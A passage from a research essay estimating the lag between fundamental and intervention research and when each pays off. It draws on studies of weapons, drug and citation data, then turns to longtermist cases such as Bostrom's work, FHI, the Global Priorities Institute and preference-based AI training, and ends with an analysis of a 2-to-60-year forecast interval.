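The technological events were recent because engineers often learned what they were missing only when they tried to build the system. About 60% of the events for the Minuteman II missile, and about 41% for the Lance missile, happened after engineering development had begun. When an engineer is already waiting for an answer, the research that provides it is used almost immediately, whether or not it taught anybody something general.

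Neither method measures the most diffuse use of science well. Sherwin and Isenson did not dispute the value of undirected science over 50 years or more. They thought it mostly entered technology in an organised form, through general theories, handbooks, textbooks and university courses. An engineer who learned quantum mechanics at 20 may use it at 50 without any historian recording it as an event. The Hindsight report describes it as hardly likely that people who knew no wave mechanics could have invented the transistor. If one counts this route, undirected science is far more useful than the 0.3% figure suggests, and some of its lags are much longer than 20 years.

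### Basic and clinical research

Medical funders often classify their grants as basic or clinical, so researchers can compare the two without reconstructing anybody's motives. Toole (2005), in *Does Public Scientific Research Complement Industry R&D Investment?*, used 18 years of data to estimate how drug companies respond when the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) spends more on each kind. His approach was a distributed lag model, which in simplified form is

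company spending in year *t* = *b*(0) × public spending in year *t* + *b*(1) × public spending in year *t* − 1 + … + other influences

Each coefficient *b* measures how strongly companies respond after a given number of years, separately for basic and clinical research. An extra dollar of basic research led to an extra \$8.38 of company spending after eight years, compared with \$2.35 over three years for clinical research.

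This implies a gap of roughly five years, although neither figure is exactly an average lag. If the response to clinical research came evenly over the three years, for example, its average lag was only 1.5 years. The comparison is still one of the cleanest available, because the funder, the companies and the endpoint are the same for both kinds of research. (The response to basic research was also more than three times as large, so the slower research was not the less influential.)

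Toole (2011), in *The Impact of Public Basic Research on Industrial Innovation*, measured the lag between public spending on basic research and a company's application for approval of a new drug, an endpoint closer to patient benefit than an increase in the company's research budget. For an average new drug, the lag was 17 to 24 years. If companies increase their research budgets eight years after the public spending, they apply for approval another 9 to 16 years later.

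Clinical research can sometimes avoid most of that wait. If a trial shows that a drug already on the market also prevents strokes, doctors can start prescribing it for that purpose. The gap between basic and clinical research may therefore be much larger than five years when measured by how long each takes to reach patients. If basic research took 20 years and the trial's results reached patients five years after it began, the gap would be 15 years.

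The estimate of 17 to 24 years is also less stable than it looks. SSTI, an American organisation concerned with science and economic development, reported an earlier version of the paper in which the lag was 17 to 19 years. That version measured the lag until the drug was on sale, which comes after the application, so the later version gives a longer upper estimate for a shorter part of the process. The estimate still has some use, but its upper end differs by five years between the two versions, which is as large as the gap in Toole's comparison of basic and clinical research.

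Other evidence from the NIH suggests that the difference might be small. Li, Azoulay and Sampat (2017), in *The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research*, linked 27 years of grants to patents and found that about 30% of the grants produced papers that patents later cited. Basic research grants were not systematically more or less likely than applied ones to produce such papers.

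That result concerns how often patents cited the research, not how soon, but a long delay would also reduce citations within the limited period the data cover. If basic research took 20 years longer to reach a patent, many of the later basic grants would not have had time to be cited, and their citation rate should have been visibly lower. The rates could have been the same only if basic research also had a considerably better chance of eventually reaching a patent. It seems more likely that basic research does not take decades longer to get from grant to patent citation.

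However, a patent may be many steps away from a treatment, and a patent on a laboratory tool counts the same as a patent on a drug. Project Retrosight, a study led by the research organisation RAND Europe and published in 2011, instead examined how 29 pieces of research on heart disease and stroke had affected health and other research after 15 to 20 years. By then, clinical research had done more for health, while basic research had influenced other research more.

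Li and colleagues and the Retrosight team can both be right, because basic research might reach patents about as often as applied research does but then take longer to help patients. Project Retrosight can't settle the question of timing, though, because after 15 to 20 years it can't distinguish basic research that will benefit patients in year 30 from basic research that never will. The project also covered only 29 cases, so a few unusually successful clinical projects could account for much of the difference.

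### Research that people use more than once

Studies that start from an invention and work backwards tend to exaggerate the lag of broadly useful research, because they can count the same discovery each time someone uses it. For example, people might use a general finding after 8, 12, 16, 20, 24 and 28 years, and an intervention study only once, after 6. Tracing all seven uses back to the research gives average lags of 18 and 6 years, a gap of 12. But people first used the general finding after 8 years, so the gap to first use is only 2.

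Measuring lag by the average age of the research behind each invention makes a finding look slower to pay off each time people discover another use for it, even though the time to its first use hasn't changed. This problem should affect fundamental research more than intervention research.

Research is often used more than once in both weapons and drugs. More than 80% of the events in Project Hindsight were used in more than one weapon system. Cleary, Jackson and Ledley (2021) traced public funding for research on the 356 new drugs that American regulators approved from 2010 to 2019, and on the drugs' 218 biological targets, the parts of the body's chemistry they act on. Because there were more drugs than targets, some research on targets must have applied to more than one drug.

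Counting only the first use can also mislead, because a minor application after 8 years might matter much less than a major one after 28. If one could measure the benefits, the best single figure would be the average lag weighted by the benefit of each use. Studies of citations and events usually count every use equally, so their estimates may be too high or too low.

### How quickly scientists and companies cite research

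Citations suggest that ideas move quickly between researchers. If they moved slowly, each stage of follow-up research would start late. In *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, Adams, Clemmons and Stephan (2006) analysed papers from 110 American universities and 200 companies from 1981 to 1999 and measured the modal lag, the age at which a paper is most likely to be cited.

| Who cites what | Modal lag |
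|---|---|
| Researchers citing papers from their own university | 1.8 years |
| Researchers citing papers from other universities | About 3 years |
| Companies citing university papers | 3.0 years |
| Companies citing other companies' papers | 3.3 years |
| Companies citing other companies' patents | 4.8 years |

The modal lag is shorter than the average because a few citations come very late. In their model, the chance of a citation first rises as news of the paper spreads and then falls as the paper becomes obsolete. With the values they estimated, it is approximately proportional to

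*L* × *e*^(−*L* ÷ *m*)

where *L* is the age of the paper and *m* is the modal lag. The average lag is then about 2*m*. A modal lag of 3 years therefore means an average of about 6 years, with about 15% of citations coming after more than 10 years and 1% after more than 20.

These figures give little support to the idea that general knowledge spreads more slowly. Science moved between companies faster than patented technology did. Among university papers, physics and biology spread faster than average, while computer science and engineering spread more slowly. Crossing from one field to another added only 0.4 years. Part of the variation came from differences in journal review times, which have nothing to do with how general the results are.

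Even so, a citation is a very early endpoint. A citation that comes after a three-year lag could precede a drug by two decades, or lead to nothing.

Lags to a patent are somewhat longer. *Tracing the Linkages Between Scientific Research and Energy Innovations* (Perrons, Jaffe and Le, 2020) found that the average time between a scientific paper and the clean-energy patent that cites it has risen from about five years to about eight since the 1980s. It also found that clean-energy technologies depended more on science than fossil-fuel technologies did. These figures cover only the translation of science into a working technology, not the time taken to do the research beforehand or to bring the technology to market afterward.

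Asking companies what they needed avoids one weakness of citations. Mansfield (1991), in *Academic Research and Industrial Innovation*, studied which new products and processes companies would have developed substantially later, or not at all, without recent academic research. This is much closer to what a funder wants to know. But he counted research as recent only if it took place within 15 years of the innovation, so an average lag from his study cannot exceed 15 years, even if companies also depended on older research.

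### Lags to productivity and treatment

Lags are much longer when measured to a later endpoint, such as productivity. *Fundamental Stocks of Knowledge and Productivity Growth* (Adams, 1990) compared the growth of academic science with later productivity in American manufacturing. The effect took about 20 years when an industry drew on science directly, and about 30 years when the knowledge reached it through other industries.

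The ten-year difference is similar to the gap for non-mission research in TRACES, although it is between two routes for academic science, not between basic and applied research. Estimates like this one also depend on finding the lag that gives the strongest statistical relationship. When science and productivity both grow fairly steadily over decades, a lag of 15 years may fit almost as well as a lag of 20.

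In medicine, the best way to see how slow basic research can be is to choose promising findings in advance and wait. Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues (2003), in *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications*, took 101 articles from six leading basic science journals, all published between 1979 and 1983. Each had clearly stated that its discovery might lead to a new way of treating or preventing disease. By October 2002, roughly 19 to 23 years later, this is how far the discoveries had got:

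| Stage | Discoveries out of 101 |
|---|---|
| At least one published randomised trial | 27 |
| At least one trial with a favourable result | 19 |
| Licensed for clinical use | 5 |
| In extensive use for the licensed purpose | 1 |

Most of these findings had therefore not paid off after about two decades, and many probably never will. Discoveries that had not led to a published human study within 10 to 12 years were unlikely to do so afterwards. Research with an author from industry reached human trials about eight times as fast (95% confidence interval 3 to 19). Industry might have sped up the work, or companies might have joined the projects that were already closest to a product.

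The result, often cited as evidence that basic research is slow, seems to be stronger evidence that it usually fails, since the average lag of the five licensed discoveries could not have been much over 20 years by 2002. Many clinical ideas fail too, so without a matching sample of promising ones, the result can't show how much slower or less successful basic research is than clinical research.

*Life Cycle of Translational Research for Medical Interventions* (Contopoulos-Ioannidis et al., 2008) started with treatments that highly cited clinical studies had found effective, and traced each one back to the first description of the discovery behind it. The median lag was 24 years.

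One can roughly estimate the gap from this by comparing each discovery with the clinical study at the end of its chain. If those studies took 5.5 years, like the median trial of HIV treatments, they started about 18 years after the discovery. That would be the largest gap in the medical evidence, but it isn't a proper measurement, because HIV trials may not have been typical and the calculation ignores the intervention research in between. If a smaller trial ten years earlier had already established most of what doctors needed to know, the gap would be about eight years.

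The long lags in medicine are also hard to divide into stages. Laboratory research on a treatment often continues while doctors are testing it on patients, and trials often continue after doctors have begun to use it. Adding up the average length of each stage, as one of the studies behind the 17-year figure did, can therefore count some years twice.

### The measured gaps

Only the studies that compare two kinds of research belong in a table of gaps.

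| Study | Comparison | Clock | Implied gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmadpoor and Jones | Papers six citation steps from a patent and papers one step away | Publication to patent | 13 years |
| Project Hindsight | Undirected and directed basic research | Idea to use in a military system | 11 years or more, from very few cases |
| Sherwin and Isenson, with the Hindsight report | Directed basic and highly applied research | Idea to use in a military system | −1 to 4 years |
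| TRACES | Non-mission and mission-oriented research | Research event to innovation | About 10 years, by interpolation |
| Toole | Public basic and clinical research | Public spending to company spending | About 5 years |
| Li and colleagues | Basic and applied grants | Grant to patent citation, without measuring the time | No sign of a large gap |
| Project Retrosight | Basic and clinical research | Effects after 15 to 20 years | Clinical research ahead, by an unknown number of years |
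| Adams (1990) | Science reaching an industry through other industries and directly | Academic research to productivity | About 10 years |
| Adams and colleagues | Companies' papers and companies' patents | Modal age when cited | −1.5 years |

A negative gap means the more basic work was faster. The measured gaps are mostly between zero and about 13 years, and they tend to be larger when the basic research was not aimed at a particular use or the endpoint was further away. This range overlaps with the lower part of Aird's but does not directly support most of the upper part. However, the studies could easily have missed some very long lags, and Hindsight could not have found any longer than about 20 years.

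Better measurements may be coming. FAS's *Research Agenda* (2026) grew out of a February 2026 workshop where academics and policymakers discussed how to estimate the return on American research spending. They treated many of the central questions as open and planned a new kind of journal to work on them.

### How far these fields resemble longtermist research

Companies in technology and medicine have customers, so they have a reason to search for old findings and pay for follow-up research. Lags should be longer in longtermism because catastrophe preparations lack customers. The difference should be greatest for fundamental research, which depends more on somebody choosing to follow it up.

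An invention has to work physically, and a drug has to pass trials before doctors can prescribe it. Much of the 17 to 24 years in Toole's later study is spent finding a compound, testing it and preparing an application. A funder who reads a new estimate and moves money from work on one catastrophe to work on another doesn't need any of these steps, so the lags in medicine are probably far longer than the lag for such a decision.

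The research that Ahmadpoor and Jones studied also only loosely matches longtermist research. They left out the social sciences, although much longtermist research is closer to economics, history or political science than to chemistry. Such research rarely leads to a patent, so their data don't measure how long it takes to influence anybody.

Longtermist researchers are also far fewer than biologists or engineers, and many of them know one another. If that makes them more like colleagues at one university than strangers at different ones, the most common lag before they cite each other's work might be closer to 1.8 years than to 3. This would speed up follow-up research, but it wouldn't do much to speed up uptake by officials or companies outside the community.

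The evidence from technology and medicine should transfer best to longtermist work that ends in a physical product. For example, a better understanding of how viruses spread through the air might lead to new ventilation equipment, which somebody would have to design, test and sell much like any other invention. The evidence should transfer less well to research on which risks deserve the most attention, because the step from a finding to a decision in that research has few parallels in either field.

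## What is known about longtermist research

Nobody seems to have published a dataset of lags for longtermist research. The available sources are a few histories that organisations have written about themselves, some outside reviews of organisations and grants, and many forum arguments about whether the research has had any effect. These contain enough dates to work out the lag in individual cases, but not enough to estimate an average.

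### Why nobody has measured the lags

Longtermist research is a young field. The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed the value of far-future lives in 1984, but Nick Bostrom's first paper on existential risk came out in 2002, and the word "longtermism" dates from 2017. Research published in 2002 has had only about 24 years to pay off, and research published in 2017 about 9, so the field is too young to show whether some fundamental research takes 50 years.

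A lot of influence is also private. Funders drop plans without announcing it, and an adviser may change a minister's mind in a meeting that nobody writes up. Several junior researchers from the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Bostrom founded at Oxford, worked for a time as government advisers on technology policy. FHI's published history doesn't record what they changed, and they may not be free to say.

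That history comes from the institute itself. Anders Sandberg worked there for most of its existence, and Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, warns that his account is neither unbiased nor complete. According to *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, FHI seems to have published no annual reports in the years around its best-known book, which makes it hard to tell what the institute then regarded as its main achievements. This matters because someone writing in 2024 can pick out the projects that turned out well, unlike someone writing in 2012.

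Accounts differ even about why the institute closed. Sandberg blames its university faculty, which stopped it from raising money or hiring from 2020 onward. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* reports that the closing statement also mentioned administrative problems. The timeline instead links the closure to a 2023 controversy about Bostrom. People will probably find it even harder to agree on what caused a government to change its mind than on the causes of this recent, public event.

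Longtermist donors have had no close equivalent to GiveWell, which evaluates charities for global health donors. The forum post *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?* complains that longtermist funds make grants and expect donors to trust them. A guest manager at one such fund replied that they would love to pay for an evaluator if someone could run it well.

### General research on existential risk

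To compare cases, the lag is measured here from the work's first publication to the first documented decision that it changed. The earlier definition starts the lag when the research begins, but starting dates usually aren't on record, whereas publication dates are. The resulting figures therefore leave out the time spent doing the research, which can be considerable. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at Open Philanthropy, thought that the analyses he learned the most from often needed 1 to 5 years of full-time work.

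Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risk is the obvious first case. It is about as broad as fundamental research gets, because the concept covers so many kinds of catastrophe.

The earliest decision that the research may have changed came in 2005, when the author and entrepreneur James Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million. *The misfit prodigy*, a profile of Bostrom, reports that Bostrom had talked to Martin about existential risk and impressed him greatly, and that a small part of the gift paid for the new institute. That would make the lag about three years. But the profile presents this as a story that people tell, and the story credits the conversation rather than Bostrom's paper. Martin already thought of this as a "make or break century". The institute's first major project was about human enhancement, so the gift didn't immediately fund much research on existential risk.

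Governments took much longer:

| Event | Date | Years since the 2002 paper |
|---|---|---|
| FHI launches a report on existential risk at Finland's embassy in London | February 2017 | 15 |
| The UN Secretary-General's report *Our Common Agenda* discusses existential risk | September 2021 | 19 to 20 |
| The US Congress passes the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act | December 2022 | Nearly 21 |

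*World leaders warned of existential risks in new report* (2017) describes the embassy launch, where the institute asked governments to do more. The event is therefore evidence of access to governments but not of a changed policy. Finland's foreign ministry had helped organise the workshop behind the report. The American law is the strongest candidate of the three because it requires officials to assess the largest risks and plan for them.

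Causes other than the 2002 paper could explain the later events. Sandberg himself writes that the pandemic had made global risks far more salient to decision-makers. *UN Secretary-General recognises existential threat from AI* reports that when the Secretary-General spoke about AI as an existential threat in 2023, he pointed to warnings from the people who develop it. Another possible cause is *The Precipice*, a book that Bostrom's colleague Toby Ord published in March 2020. Ord advised the Secretary-General's office, and the British Prime Minister quoted him at the UN in September 2021. If the book rather than the paper led to *Our Common Agenda*, the lag is about a year and a half instead of more than 19 years.

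Ord's book might not have been written without Bostrom's paper, and the evidence doesn't show which of the two the officials needed. The paper's lag is therefore about 3 years if one accepts a story about a donor, or about 20 if one accepts a rather loose connection to governments.

### Superintelligence and the forecasts of AI

In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, and its chapter on AI grew into *Superintelligence*, published in July 2014. Elon Musk publicly recommended the book in August, and the following January he gave \$10 million for research on AI safety. FHI's researchers received \$1.8 million in the first round of grants from the organisation that distributed Musk's donation.

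Musk donated about six months after the book was published, a shorter lag than nearly any measured in medicine or technology. But he had been talking about the dangers of AI before the book came out, so he might have given the money anyway. Including the five years of writing, which began in 2009, the lag is between five and six years.

The book seems to have changed one organisation before publication. As the work on AI grew, FHI made AI a main topic and hired two technical safety researchers, in 2011 and 2012. Under the rule, the lag is therefore negative, by two or three years. This can happen in small fields, where the people who make a finding may also be the people who act on it.

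Open Philanthropy commissioned reports forecasting when transformative AI might arrive and had the money to act on them, but it is hard to name a grant that they changed. Ajeya Cotra circulated the draft of the best-known report in September 2020, and together the reports ran to about 355,000 words. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to lead Open Philanthropy, relied on them in essays the next year. But he had made risks from AI a priority in 2016, when he already thought there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. The reports may have made him more confident in that decision.

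They didn't settle the question for other people either. In 2022 Muehlhauser still thought a lack of strategic clarity was the main obstacle to reducing risk from AI. People who shared his motives disagreed widely about when advanced AI would arrive and how hard it would be to align.

Muehlhauser's own 2017 report on consciousness, which asks which kinds of beings might have morally relevant experiences, has better evidence of influence. By 2022 he could say that it had helped lead Open Philanthropy to expand its animal welfare grants to include fish, so the lag was under five years. The report isn't longtermist research, and the evidence of its influence comes from Muehlhauser himself, but he worked at Open Philanthropy and was in a good position to know.

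### The Global Priorities Institute

The Global Priorities Institute opened at Oxford in 2018 and soon made longtermism its main subject. Its work is the closest case to pure fundamental research, because its philosophers and economists studied questions such as how to value future people and how to make decisions when the consequences are very unclear.

In its review of 2020–21, the institute said it had a reasonably clear idea of what it hoped to have helped bring about in "(say) fifty years' time". It had no agreed quantitative indicators of progress even towards its nearer goals, so it used crude ones such as the number of papers. A project to design better indicators stopped when the research manager resigned. One reader asked what the institute planned to do with its research, and whether it simply hoped the ideas would percolate.

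The Global Priorities Institute closed in July 2025. Its closing page lists its papers, workshops and the universities where its former research assistants went, but no decisions that its research had changed. There may still have been some. The institute expected much of its influence to come through the effective altruism community, and a donor who gives differently after reading a working paper has no reason to report it.

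One can at least measure how long the papers took to reach journals. The 2020–21 review lists eight papers. By the closure, three had appeared in journals, after about two or three years each, and a fourth was forthcoming. The closing page still lists the other four as working papers, though one was also a book chapter. People could read all eight from the start, so the delay need only have held up those who waited for peer review before taking the ideas seriously.

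### Research on particular interventions

The intervention case with the best-documented dates is a method for training AI systems on human preferences. In June 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a paper that applied it to simulated robots and video games. A person watches two short clips of the system's behaviour and picks the better one. A second model learns from these choices to predict what people will prefer, and the system is trained to behave in ways that this model rates highly. Fewer than a thousand comparisons were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

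In January 2022 OpenAI made language models trained this way the default for its paying customers, 4.6 years after the paper. It had already been testing them with customers for over a year, so the lag to first use was closer to 3.5 years. This is very well documented because OpenAI itself described the method.

The case is less typical than it looks. The researchers worked for the company that used the result, which removed most of the usual delay before a result is used. The method also made the models more useful as products, so OpenAI or a competitor would probably have developed something similar without any concern about safety. People who work on AI safety have argued about whether the method did good overall, since it helped make chatbots commercially successful and may have sped up the race to build stronger systems.

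Research on resilient foods (also called alternative foods) is a much slower case. David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce published a book on them in 2014, and Denkenberger later co-founded the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) to continue the work. Sandberg joined its board. There is no well-documented case of a government changing its food plans because of this research, so the lag to that outcome is already nearly 12 years, and the change may never happen. The research is concrete and specific, but without demand for the food, that evidently wasn't enough to produce results quickly.

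| Work | Kind | First published | Candidate decision | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's paper on existential risks | Fundamental | 2002 | Martin's gift, 2005 | About 3, on weak evidence |
| The same paper | Fundamental | 2002 | American law, 2022 | Nearly 21, on weak evidence |
| *Superintelligence* | Fundamental | 2014 | Musk's donation, 2015 | About 0.5, though he was already worried |
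| Muehlhauser's report on consciousness | Fundamental | 2017 | Grants for fish welfare, by 2022 | Under 5 |
| Open Philanthropy's AI forecasts | Fundamental | 2020 | None identified | Unknown |
| Global Priorities Institute papers | Fundamental | From 2018 | None documented | Unknown |
| Learning from human preferences | Intervention | 2017 | OpenAI's default models, 2022 | 4.6 |
| Resilient foods | Intervention | 2014 | None well documented | Nearly 12 so far |

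Averaging these figures would be a mistake because they come from well-known cases, and research tends to become well known because it had some visible effect. Adding one more book that had a quick effect, or one more unused food study, would also change the average by years. The cases show that general research can probably change a private funder's decision within five years, and that very specific research can go unused for more than ten. How close the researchers are to the decision-maker seems to explain the speed at least as well as the kind of research does.

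### What the evaluations measured

Most evaluations of longtermist research count things that happen well before any effect on the world. FHI's final report is a good example, because it is long and quite candid, and it still stops short of effects:

| What it reports | Example |
|---|---|
| Output | 40 journal papers and 5 books between November 2005 and July 2007 |
| Money moved | A grant of £13.3 million from Open Philanthropy in 2018 |
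| Attention | Invitations for eight of its staff to speak to the UK Parliament |
| Changed beliefs | Topics that once drew sneers became respectable |
| Effects on the world | Claims of influence, without measurements |

Money is easy to count, but it may be the most misleading of these measures. Sandberg writes that the 2018 grant was then the largest donation in the history of the philosophy faculty, and that a large part of it remained unspent because the faculty limited hiring, so that part didn't fund the research it was meant for. *Democratising Risk*, an academic critique of the field, notes that institutions working on existential risk have received hundreds of millions of dollars. That shows that research changed what donors did, but it would show an effect on the world only if the institutions went on to reduce the risk.

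Counting donations as the pay-off can also make a field look productive when it is mostly funding itself. Suppose one institute's report persuades a donor to give \$5 million to a second institute, whose report persuades another donor to give \$5 million to a third. This would count as two changed decisions and \$10 million moved, even though nobody outside the three institutes, apart from the donors, has done anything differently.

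Rethink Priorities has surveyed the people who use its research about what difference it made to them. This measures changed decisions more directly than counting papers does. But people who found the research useful are more likely to answer, and they may credit a report for something they would have done anyway. Unless the survey asks about the stakes, a response from a student who changed their mind about a topic also looks much like one from a grantmaker who moved millions in funding.

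Nuño Sempere, an independent researcher, has produced some of the few outside reviews. In 2021 he reviewed a longtermist fund's grants from 2018 and 2019, judging whether each project had done what the fund hoped. He also wrote short evaluations of several longtermist organisations, including ALLFED and Rethink Priorities. He worked mainly from public information, which was too limited to judge a sizeable share of the grants. Even a perfect review of these grants could have revealed little about long lags, because the oldest were about three years old and a project that meets its goals in that time may still have no effect after thirty years.

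These evaluations are fairly informative about whether organisations did the work they promised, and somewhat informative about whether readers valued it. They contain very little about how long the research takes to pay off.

### Whether new ideas are drying up

OscarD (2025), in *Are longtermist ideas getting harder to find?*, tried a different test. He imagined being a junior adviser to the head of a large longtermist organisation, with the task of reading the 2025 collection *Essays on Longtermism* and passing on any new insight that could significantly change what the organisation did. He found surprisingly few. Sorting the essays by the reason he gave for rejecting each one gives these totals:

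| Reason | Essays |
|---|---|
| A good idea, but already published | 4 |
| Relies on moral or empirical assumptions he doesn't share | 12 |
| Shares his assumptions, but has little practical use | 14 |

OscarD gave seven of the 30 essays an honourable mention. The middle row depends on the reader as much as on the essays. He expects radical progress in AI this century and a future in which digital minds far outnumber biological ones, so he set aside essays on ageing, falling populations and animals. Someone who doubts those predictions might find several of the 12 useful. OscarD also read only parts of some essays.

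To show that his standard wasn't impossibly high, he listed older ideas that would have met it, such as existential risk, early work on digital minds, and saving money to give later. He favoured the explanation that academic collections exist to make a field respectable, while new ideas appear first in blog posts and working papers. He also took seriously the possibility that earlier researchers had already found the easy ideas, though he thought one book was only weak evidence for that.

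A commenter from within the field agreed that such ideas were harder to find than in about 2017, but thought people slightly overrated the big ideas. In the commenter's view, longtermism can't guide action until someone has also argued that people can predict some of their effects on the far future, and perhaps that the present is an unusually important time. If the commenter is right, the ideas on OscarD's list may have needed less exciting follow-up research before they could pay off, and more big ideas wouldn't have made that happen sooner.

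### The argument that longtermism has produced nothing new to do

In December 2025 a post on the Effective Altruism Forum asked why, eight years after the word was coined, longtermism still hadn't produced a promising intervention. To count, an intervention had to meet four criteria:

- It is promising, with strong evidence and reasoning behind it.
- It is novel, meaning that someone associated with longtermism first proposed it after 2017 and explicitly connected it with longtermism.
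- It is actionable now or soon.
- It is genuinely longtermist, so people wouldn't want to do it anyway for the sake of the near future.

The writer found no candidate that met all four criteria. Reducing existential risk isn't new, because Bostrom was writing about it in 2002. Promoting economic growth and moral progress isn't new either, and both benefit people alive today. Space exploration might matter a great deal in the very long run, but a richer society could do it better in a century, which is a reason to wait.

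The longest part of the post is about patient philanthropy, the proposal that foundations invest their money for a century or more before spending it. The writer objected that the foundations would own an unacceptable share of all wealth within 500 years. Ordinary foundations could also respond to future emergencies, and a plan to save money doesn't tell anyone what to spend it on.

Several people replied that the 2017 cut-off made no sense because people often use an idea long before they name it. One commenter thought the many interventions against existential risk were the answer to the question. Another said that an old idea isn't necessarily well studied, and that the long-run future could still be neglected because few people outside effective altruism had worked on it.

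A more important reply was that longtermism could be useful without new interventions, by changing which existing ones people fund. One commenter compared it to the discovery that a diabetes drug also causes weight loss, which gave many people a new reason to take it. Another described someone who would fund global development if they considered only people alive now and in the near future, but who funds pandemic preparedness, an existing cause, because of the many people who might live later.

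The writer largely accepted this. If a new idea showed that the world should spend twice as much on asteroid defence, the extra spending would count. But the writer thought all the compelling arguments for such changes were older than the word "longtermism", and that its promoters had presented a new name as a new idea.

That narrows the disagreement a lot. For the speed of fundamental research, it doesn't matter whether Bostrom was a longtermist in 2002 or only in retrospect, as long as he was doing the relevant kind of research. The novelty criterion also excludes part of what Aird expects fundamental research to do, which is to help people choose among actions they already know about. The fourth criterion excludes some of the most likely successes. If AI is as dangerous as many longtermists believe, preventing a disaster is worth doing for people alive today, and research that led people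 to prevent one would fail the test because the danger was near.

The post is still a fair challenge to research that began after 2017 and aimed to find new interventions. As its writer pointed out in the comments, William MacAskill's Forethought Foundation operated for about six years without producing an intervention that met the post's criteria.

### Slow or never

In another reply, a commenter suggested that a thousand years of tiny steps in moral progress could add up to something huge without ever seeming significant within one lifetime. This is close to saying that the critics were looking too soon. The suggestion could be true, but someone could say the same of research that is achieving nothing.

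How much should eight years without a result count against the research? Suppose researchers produce ten independent ideas, spread evenly over the eight years, and all of them will eventually pay off. Suppose also that each idea waiting to pay off is equally likely to do so in any year, with an average lag of *m* years. The chance that any one idea is still waiting at the end is

(*m* ÷ 8) × (1 − *e*^(−8 ÷ *m*))

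and the chance that all ten are still waiting is that number to the power of ten. The last column is for someone who began by thinking it equally likely that all the ideas would pay off and that none ever would.

| Average lag | Chance of no pay-off yet | Remaining confidence that they will pay off |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 30 years | 27% | 21% |
| 60 years | 52% | 34% |
| Any, but with a minimum of 10 years | 100% | 50% |

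If the post is right that no ideas have paid off yet, someone who expected them to take about five years should have given up by now, and someone who expected 30 years should be noticeably more pessimistic than in 2017. But if every idea needs at least ten years of follow-up research and uptake, the lack of results so far is no evidence. Assuming ten independent ideas is also generous. If the ideas all depend on the same missing piece, they are more like one idea, and with an average lag of 30 years the confidence falls only from 50% to 47%.

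So counting new interventions can't yet distinguish research that will be useful later from research that never will be. Checking for follow-up research would be more informative. If an idea will eventually be used, someone should be developing it now, and an idea that nobody has worked on for ten years will probably never be used. The closure of both Oxford institutes is therefore a bad sign, though not a decisive one, because FHI's AI governance team had already left to form an independent organisation in 2021, and the Global Priorities Institute expects other researchers to continue parts of its work.

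Better evidence would require choosing ideas before anyone knows how they turn out, as the study of 101 promising medical discoveries did. OscarD's list could be a start, if somebody recorded which decision each idea should change and checked in 2045 whether it had. Most ideas on the list are already well known, so the ones that aren't would make a fairer sample.

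## How much confidence the evidence supports

Nobody has measured the lags of longtermist research, so any estimate of the gap is partly a judgement. Aird's 90% interval of 2 to 60 years looks cautiously wide, but two people could both accept it and still disagree about whether the gap is likely to exceed 20 years.

### What the interval leaves open

Aird didn't say which gaps within his range he found most likely, or how the remaining 10% divides between gaps below 2 years and gaps above 60. Suppose he meant 5% on each side. One natural reading is a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the gap follows a bell curve, so most gaps are fairly small and a few are very large. Guesstimate's *input types*, the documentation for a tool that calculates with uncertain numbers, interprets lognormal ranges this way, with 5% on each side. On this reading

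median = √(2 × 60) ≈ 11 years

log standard deviation = ln(60 ÷ 2) ÷ (2 × 1.645) ≈ 1.03

mean = median × *e*^(1.03² ÷ 2) ≈ 19 years

Another reading is a normal distribution, an ordinary bell curve centred halfway between 2 and 60.

| | Lognormal | Normal |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap | 11 years | 31 years |
| Mean gap | 19 years | 31 years |
| Chance that the gap is negative | 0% | 4% |
| Chance that it exceeds 10 years | 54% | 88% |
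| Chance that it exceeds 20 years | 28% | 73% |
| Chance that it exceeds 30 years | 16% | 52% |

The interval alone therefore doesn't show whether Aird thought a gap of decades was likely. The chance of a gap over 20 years also depends on how the 10% outside the interval is divided. If the distribution is lognormal, that chance is 28% with an even split, 17% with 8% below 2 years and 2% above 60, and 39% with 2% below and 8% above.

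Aird's other remarks fit the lognormal reading better. He wrote that he wouldn't be surprised if the need for follow-up research created a gap of several decades, which would be an odd way to describe something he thought more likely than not. The probabilities he gave for his two reasons also limit how likely a gap above ten years can be. If those are the only reasons, such a gap requires fundamental research either to take at least ten years longer to conduct, to which he gave about 30%, or to need more follow-up, to which he gave about 80%. If these are independent, there is a 14% chance (0.7 × 0.2) that neither is true, so the chance of a gap above ten years is at most 86%. The normal reading requires 88%, slightly above that limit, while the lognormal reading requires only 54%.

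But the lognormal reading rules out a negative gap, even though fundamental research could pay off sooner than intervention research. Epidemiologists face a similar problem when measuring the time between the first symptoms of one person and those of someone that person infects, because the second person sometimes develops symptoms first. Charniga, Park and colleagues (2024) recommend distributions that accept negative values for such delays in *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases*. A skewed distribution with some probability below zero would probably represent the gap better than either reading in the table.

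### Whether Aird's two reasons could fail together

Aird gave a 30% chance that fundamental research doesn't take longer to conduct and a 20% chance that it doesn't need more follow-up. If these are independent, there is a 6% chance (0.3 × 0.2) that both are true, which roughly matches the 5% chance of a gap below 2 years at the low end of the interval.

The two reasons may not fail independently, though. If researchers can make general questions precise quickly, they may both finish sooner and produce findings that can be used immediately, so both reasons would fail for the same cause. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two failures, the chance that both happen rises to 15%, and it could be as high as 20%. The correlation could also be negative. Researchers who spend three extra years working out what a finding implies for each possible action may save others those three years later.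 Both reasons would then rarely fail together.

The gap could be below 2 years even if only one of Aird's two reasons is wrong. For example, fundamental research might need one more year of follow-up but take no longer to conduct, or it might need five more years of follow-up but take four years less to conduct. Decision-makers might also act sooner on general findings, a possibility Aird's two reasons don't cover. A 5% probability of a gap below 2 years therefore seems too low, and something like 20% to 30% is easier to defend.

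### Lags that have not finished yet

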